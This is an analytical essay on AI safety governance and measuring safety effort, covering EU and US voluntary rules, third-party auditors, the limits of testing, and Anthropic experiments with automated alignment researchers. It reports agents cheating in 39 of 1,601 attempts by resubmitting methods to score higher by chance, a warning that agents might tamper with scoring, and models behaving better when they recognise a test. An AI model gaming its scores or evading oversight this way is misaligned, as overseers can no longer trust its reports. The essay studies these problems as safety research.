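The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its chapter on the most capable models, signatories define in advance which risks are acceptable and proceed only if their assessment meets those criteria. Their management must also ensure that the people responsible for managing the risks have appropriate resources, including staff, money and compute.

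The Code sets no percentage, so a company that doubled its capabilities budget without making its models more dangerous would have the same duty as before. It would have to provide more resources for safety if a cheap new training method made its models much more dangerous, even if its budget had not grown. This works like the difficulty rule and has the same weakness, because a regulator can't easily say what is "appropriate" without knowing how much work the problem needs. The duty may be most useful for obvious failures. For example, a safety team as short of compute as Leike's reportedly was at OpenAI would have a strong complaint.

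The EU rules also cover less of the development process than Bengio wanted, at least as OpenAI applies them. The process for assessing and reducing risk in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers externally deployed models. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks from models getting around oversight.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026, is less demanding. The Associated Press described it as an agreement for companies to police themselves, with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force. It also doesn't set an amount of safety research, so a company could have excellent controls and auditors while spending 1% of its research budget on safety.

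Auditors can still make it harder for a company to ignore its own standard. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November and presented this as fulfilling the Accord. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months. The team will assess two things a safety case needs evidence on: whether training rewarded models for subverting safeguards, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour.

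Apollo can publish unfavourable conclusions, but OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential evidence. thezvi praises the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than Altman promised. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that, after an earlier pilot, METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. Anthropic gave METR "employee-like access" but told staff not to share model architectures. An auditor who can't see a model's design may struggle to judge whether monitors will keep working on it.

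### How much a passed test proves

Tests can miss dangers even when everybody is honest. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 tries. That still allows up to 1,000 failures in a million uses. To be equally confident that it fails less than once in a million tries, the tester needs about three million tests without a failure. Testing effort therefore has to grow with the level of safety demanded, and also with the number of uses if total failures must stay low.

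The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. Testers can underestimate a model's abilities, too. In 2024 Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts. A model with a 20% chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt has an 89% chance of completing it at least once in ten independent attempts.

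Defenders of the result rule can reply that a safety case should contain much more than test scores. It can include arguments that a model lacks the ability to do serious damage, or that other safeguards would hold if its training failed. Bengio himself doubts that anyone can guarantee perfect safety, and wants several layers of defence. Uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold can also count against the developer. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this conclusion was more subjective than it would like and that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out. Despite judging that the model was below the threshold, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by it.

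Undetected dangers are a problem for spending rules as well. A company that spends a third of its budget on safety and then releases a model it has misunderstood is no safer than one that releases a model after misunderstanding its test results.

### When developers set their own standards

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic changed its requirements "somewhat when inconvenient" and has now basically given up hard commitments. In May 2025, for example, the company narrowed its main security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. In May 2026 it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, explaining that the new version better matched the threat it was concerned about.

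Some changes to safety thresholds are improvements. In 2024 Anthropic stopped requiring stronger safeguards when a model reached an early level of autonomous ability, because it no longer thought that level needed them. A company that could never revise its thresholds would waste effort on harmless models and might miss new dangers. But a company that benefits from a lower standard is a poor judge of whether lowering it is justified.

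Companies also weaken their promises about effort, as OpenAI did with its 20% pledge, so this is mainly a problem with voluntary rules. But a broken promise is fairly easy to recognise when it specifies a well-defined percentage, whereas people can disagree indefinitely about whether an argument is "strong". For that reason, Anthropic itself recommends that third parties decide which safety arguments are adequate.

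In December 2026, OpenAI similarly proposed shared standards that would require companies to prove they have adequate safeguards before their models pass each capability threshold, according to InfoCom. Companies that take more precautions would then be at less of a disadvantage. The proposal leaves open how the standards would be enforced. It would also define the thresholds partly by how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI's chief scientist admits is hard to compare between laboratories.

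David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he quit, doubts that rules are enough. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he thinks the main problem is a culture that rushes from one launch to the next. He wants laboratories to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with backup systems that catch human mistakes. His criticism is a good reason to distrust a safety case that a team finishes the night before a launch, but it is a weaker objection to letting an outsider postpone the launch.

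### Research for standards nobody can meet yet

A standard for the models of 2030 specifies what a company will have to prove, but not which research to fund in 2026. The company may fund the wrong research, or hope that a competitor will do the work. If it also doubts that anyone will enforce the standard, it will hire too few people, like the company in the table that expects only a one-in-four chance of enforcement.

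The simplest reply is that under a result rule, neglected research leads to delay instead of disaster, because a company without the proof has to wait. This works if the rule binds everyone and the missing research takes a year or two. If it takes 25 years, as in Soares's example of work that cannot be hurried, companies and governments will be under enormous pressure to abandon the rule. Anthropic gave up its unconditional commitment because it thought it was becoming likely that it would have to pause alone, though it had not yet had to.

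Early research can therefore help companies meet the standard and reduce the pressure to lower it. Bengio's spending minimum is one way to pay for that research, and Anthropic's Roadmap is another. Neither shows how much research will be enough, but both let researchers start before a company has a finished model and a financial reason to argue that the standard is too high.

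## Anthropic's test of automated safety researchers

Some of that early research may need fewer human researchers than people have assumed. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports an Anthropic experiment in which AI agents did alignment research with very little help. The paper's first version had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

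The experiment measured how much the agents' work improved a model, rather than the people, money or chips used. It is therefore a useful case for considering whether safety research is better measured by its output than by the effort that goes into it.

### Ten failures and a score

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's models. They tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small, openly available models:

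| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure |
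| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the research literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the other agents' results, chose a method, and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing how well it worked. A monitor checked the code. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip, and a separate program scored it. Agents could use almost any training method and build their own data, but could not train on test questions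 or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closed:

(score after − score before) / (1 − score before).

A model that improves from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five such benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%, and a method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

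Anthropic kept another benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. For all ten failures, models trained with the agents' top method scored better on this hidden benchmark than the untrained model. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced almost every failure in Petri, a tool that uses simulated conversations to try to provoke bad behaviour. Ren and colleagues found that many safety scores rise simply because models become more capable. That is unlikely to explain these gains, because the agents trained the same small models throughout and had no stronger model to copy.

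Overall, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Anthropic.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human safety researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had at least a year's experience, had written a paper on one of the failures, and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The team then carried out the ideas and scored them the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

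Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison between the agents and the human researchers, because the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, whereas the agents tried roughly 150 methods on a failure and learned from each one. The best of 150 noisy scores is probably also partly due to luck. Researchers at leading laboratories, with more time and better incentives, might also have had stronger ideas.

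The comparison also depends on which human score is used. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six researchers' ideas closed an average of 20%. But Anthropic also says that the agents' best method was 20% better than the best human idea, which implies that one researcher's idea closed between 60% and just over 70% of the gap without any trial runs.

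In a separate comparison, 30 groups of agents each started from a human idea and 30 chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on such problems, although both sets began by reading human-written literature.

### Output as a yardstick

The experiment suggests that effort is a poor guide to achievement. Anthropic paid human researchers $150 an hour, so one who used all eight hours cost $1,200. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960 in model use, at $4 an hour each, plus the chips for training. The two efforts cost similar amounts, although the agents worked 30 times as many hours. A funder could not tell from either comparison that the agents produced the better method.

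Counting outputs would be just as misleading, because it would greatly overstate progress in safety research. Across all runs, the agents wrote up 1,601 methods, each in its own short paper, but only a few were worth keeping.

The score is better than either because it measures a change in the model, but converting it into a reduction in risk is hard. If the scores were failure rates, closing 85% of the gap would make failures almost seven times rarer, a bit less than what Hendrycks and Mazeika call one nine. That is useful progress for a chatbot that flatters people, but far from enough for a system that could cause a catastrophe. Scores for different failures also shouldn't be added up, since closing half the gap on power seeking may matter far more than closing all of it on sycophancy.

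A follow-up test is closer to how a laboratory might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, on all ten failures together. With about 2,400 training examples, the agent closed 65% of the gap. Anthropic's full alignment training, a much larger effort, closed 72% in the released version. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the full training also deals with problems that the ten tests don't measure.

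An absolute measure of output does not include capabilities effort, so a laboratory that doubled its capabilities staff would not have to close a larger share of the deception gap. But Chen and colleagues point out that tests become too easy as models improve, so somebody has to keep writing harder ones. Capability would therefore still affect how much safety work is needed.

### What happens to headcounts

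Agents also make a ratio of people much harder to interpret. If they multiply the work of each safety researcher at the imaginary laboratory by five and that of each capabilities researcher by ten, the ratio of safety work to capabilities work falls from 6.4% to 3.2% with no change in staff. If the multipliers are swapped, the ratio rises to 12.8%.

Anthropic's index of automated research gives an idea of how quickly Claude is taking on the company's AI research and development. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index applies a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy, to internal work records such as Slack messages. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports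 that in more than 90% of the work, Claude at least did large parts under close direction. It was not fully autonomous in any area. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI-generated work is risky.

The 26% covers all AI research and development, and Anthropic's headline figures don't divide it into safety and capabilities. Anthropic gives a share for safety only in its separate measurement of compute allocation, which put safety at 6% of research compute (12% of the AI-driven part) for the week in July.

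Those two percentages allow a rough comparison that Anthropic doesn't make. Suppose AI-driven research used a quarter of all research compute. Safety work within it would then be 3% of the total, or half of all safety compute. Capabilities work within it would be 22% of the total, or 23% of all capabilities compute. Whatever the fraction, safety compute was a little over twice as likely as capabilities compute to go to AI-driven work. This could mean that Anthropic has automated safety research faster than capabilities research. It could also mean that a few enormous training runs started by people used most of the capabilities compute.

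Counting agents wouldn't be a very good way to measure safety effort. If 12% of the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main platform did safety work, those 3,600 agents would be six times the number of technical safety workers in McAleese's worldwide count. But an agent's task may be anything from designing an experiment to correcting a line of code, and a company can start or stop thousands of agents in an afternoon.

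### Work that has no score

Chen and colleagues chose problems that are unusually easy to automate. Researchers already knew about each failure, had built tests for it, and could see the result of an attempt within about an hour. A new or very rare failure has no benchmark for agents to improve on. The experiment also didn't check whether the improvements last through long further training on other tasks, where new bad behaviour might appear.

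Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the other kind of work. They gave agents the central questions from two unpublished conference papers and asked the papers' authors to review what the agents wrote. One question was how to describe and control language models' personas, and the other was how to detect when data no longer resemble what a model learned from. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did so well in Anthropic's experiment. They had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus money for chips.

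The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no human help, but the authors rejected both of their papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas but dropped them after small, weak tests and settled for negative findings that the evidence didn't support. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of rethinking the research.

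Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so doubling the budget would not have improved their results. This is another reason to distrust effort as a measure.

The study is limited because it covers only two papers and because the reviewers, who had already answered the question in their own way, knew that an AI had written the work. But the agents' own reviewing tool never accepted a draft either, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in similar ways. Newer models may do better, but in November 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, all fell short of Epoch's standard for employees on real tasks from its own work, though these were not tests of safety research.

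The people who ran Anthropic's test could tell that the papers were bad. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about alignment research whose errors neither people nor agents notice. If agents try to align the next model and find no solution, everyone knows there is more to do, but if they produce a convincing but mistaken argument that the model is safe, a company may confidently go ahead.

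Findings on questions with no automatic score may have to count as zero until someone has checked them. Suppose agents produce 1,000 such findings a year, and the people able to judge them can properly examine 50. Usable output is then at most 50 a year, even if the agents become ten times faster. A headcount becomes informative again, but it should count the people who can check the work.

Even scores need to be protected from cheating. Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. None of those attempts became a reported result. The team warns that its agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and that more determined ones might tamper with the scoring.

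### Does safety keep pace?

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks how alignment can keep up with models that help build their successors, and whether those models can give alignment researchers the same help. On the optimistic view they can, so a laboratory could keep safety's share of its effort constant and safety research would speed up along with everything else.

There is a good argument for this view. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an earlier Anthropic experiment and says that alignment has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Agents that cost $4 an hour are very useful to a field with that shortage. Safety research might even gain more from them than capabilities research, if safety is short of people while capabilities is mainly short of chips.

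The opposing view is that the same agents speed up capabilities research more, because its results are easier to score. A lab can quickly see whether a model writes better code or costs less to train. Chen and colleagues themselves warn that alignment "may improve more slowly than capability", since the harder failures may appear only when agents work for days, which would make each test of a fix take much longer.

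A simple calculation, which is not in any of these papers, illustrates the disagreement. Suppose agents are ten times as fast as people at work that has a clear score, and don't speed up the rest. If half of safety work has a clear score, safety research becomes 1.8 times as fast overall. If 80% of capabilities work does, capabilities research becomes 3.6 times as fast. A constant share of effort then produces about half as much safety progress for each unit of capabilities progress, so the laboratory would have to nearly double its ratio of safety to capabilities effort to compensate. If half of each kind of work has a clear score, the old ratio is still enough.

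Nobody has measured those percentages. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the development of leading models depends on open-ended research, which their agents did badly, and how much depends on improving a known score. If capabilities research also depends heavily on human judgment, the gap between it and safety research may be small.

There is better evidence that development is accelerating. AP (2026) reported that METR examined internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic, and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions, saying the details could help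 others go faster. He also agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

If safety research at Anthropic has also doubled its pace, a constant share of effort still produces as much safety progress for each step in capability. If it has sped up by only half, the same share produces a quarter less. The pessimistic view seems more likely for the most important problems, because they lack a good score. Anthropic could provide much better evidence by publishing its automation index separately for safety and capabilities, along with how much of the automated safety work people have been able to check.
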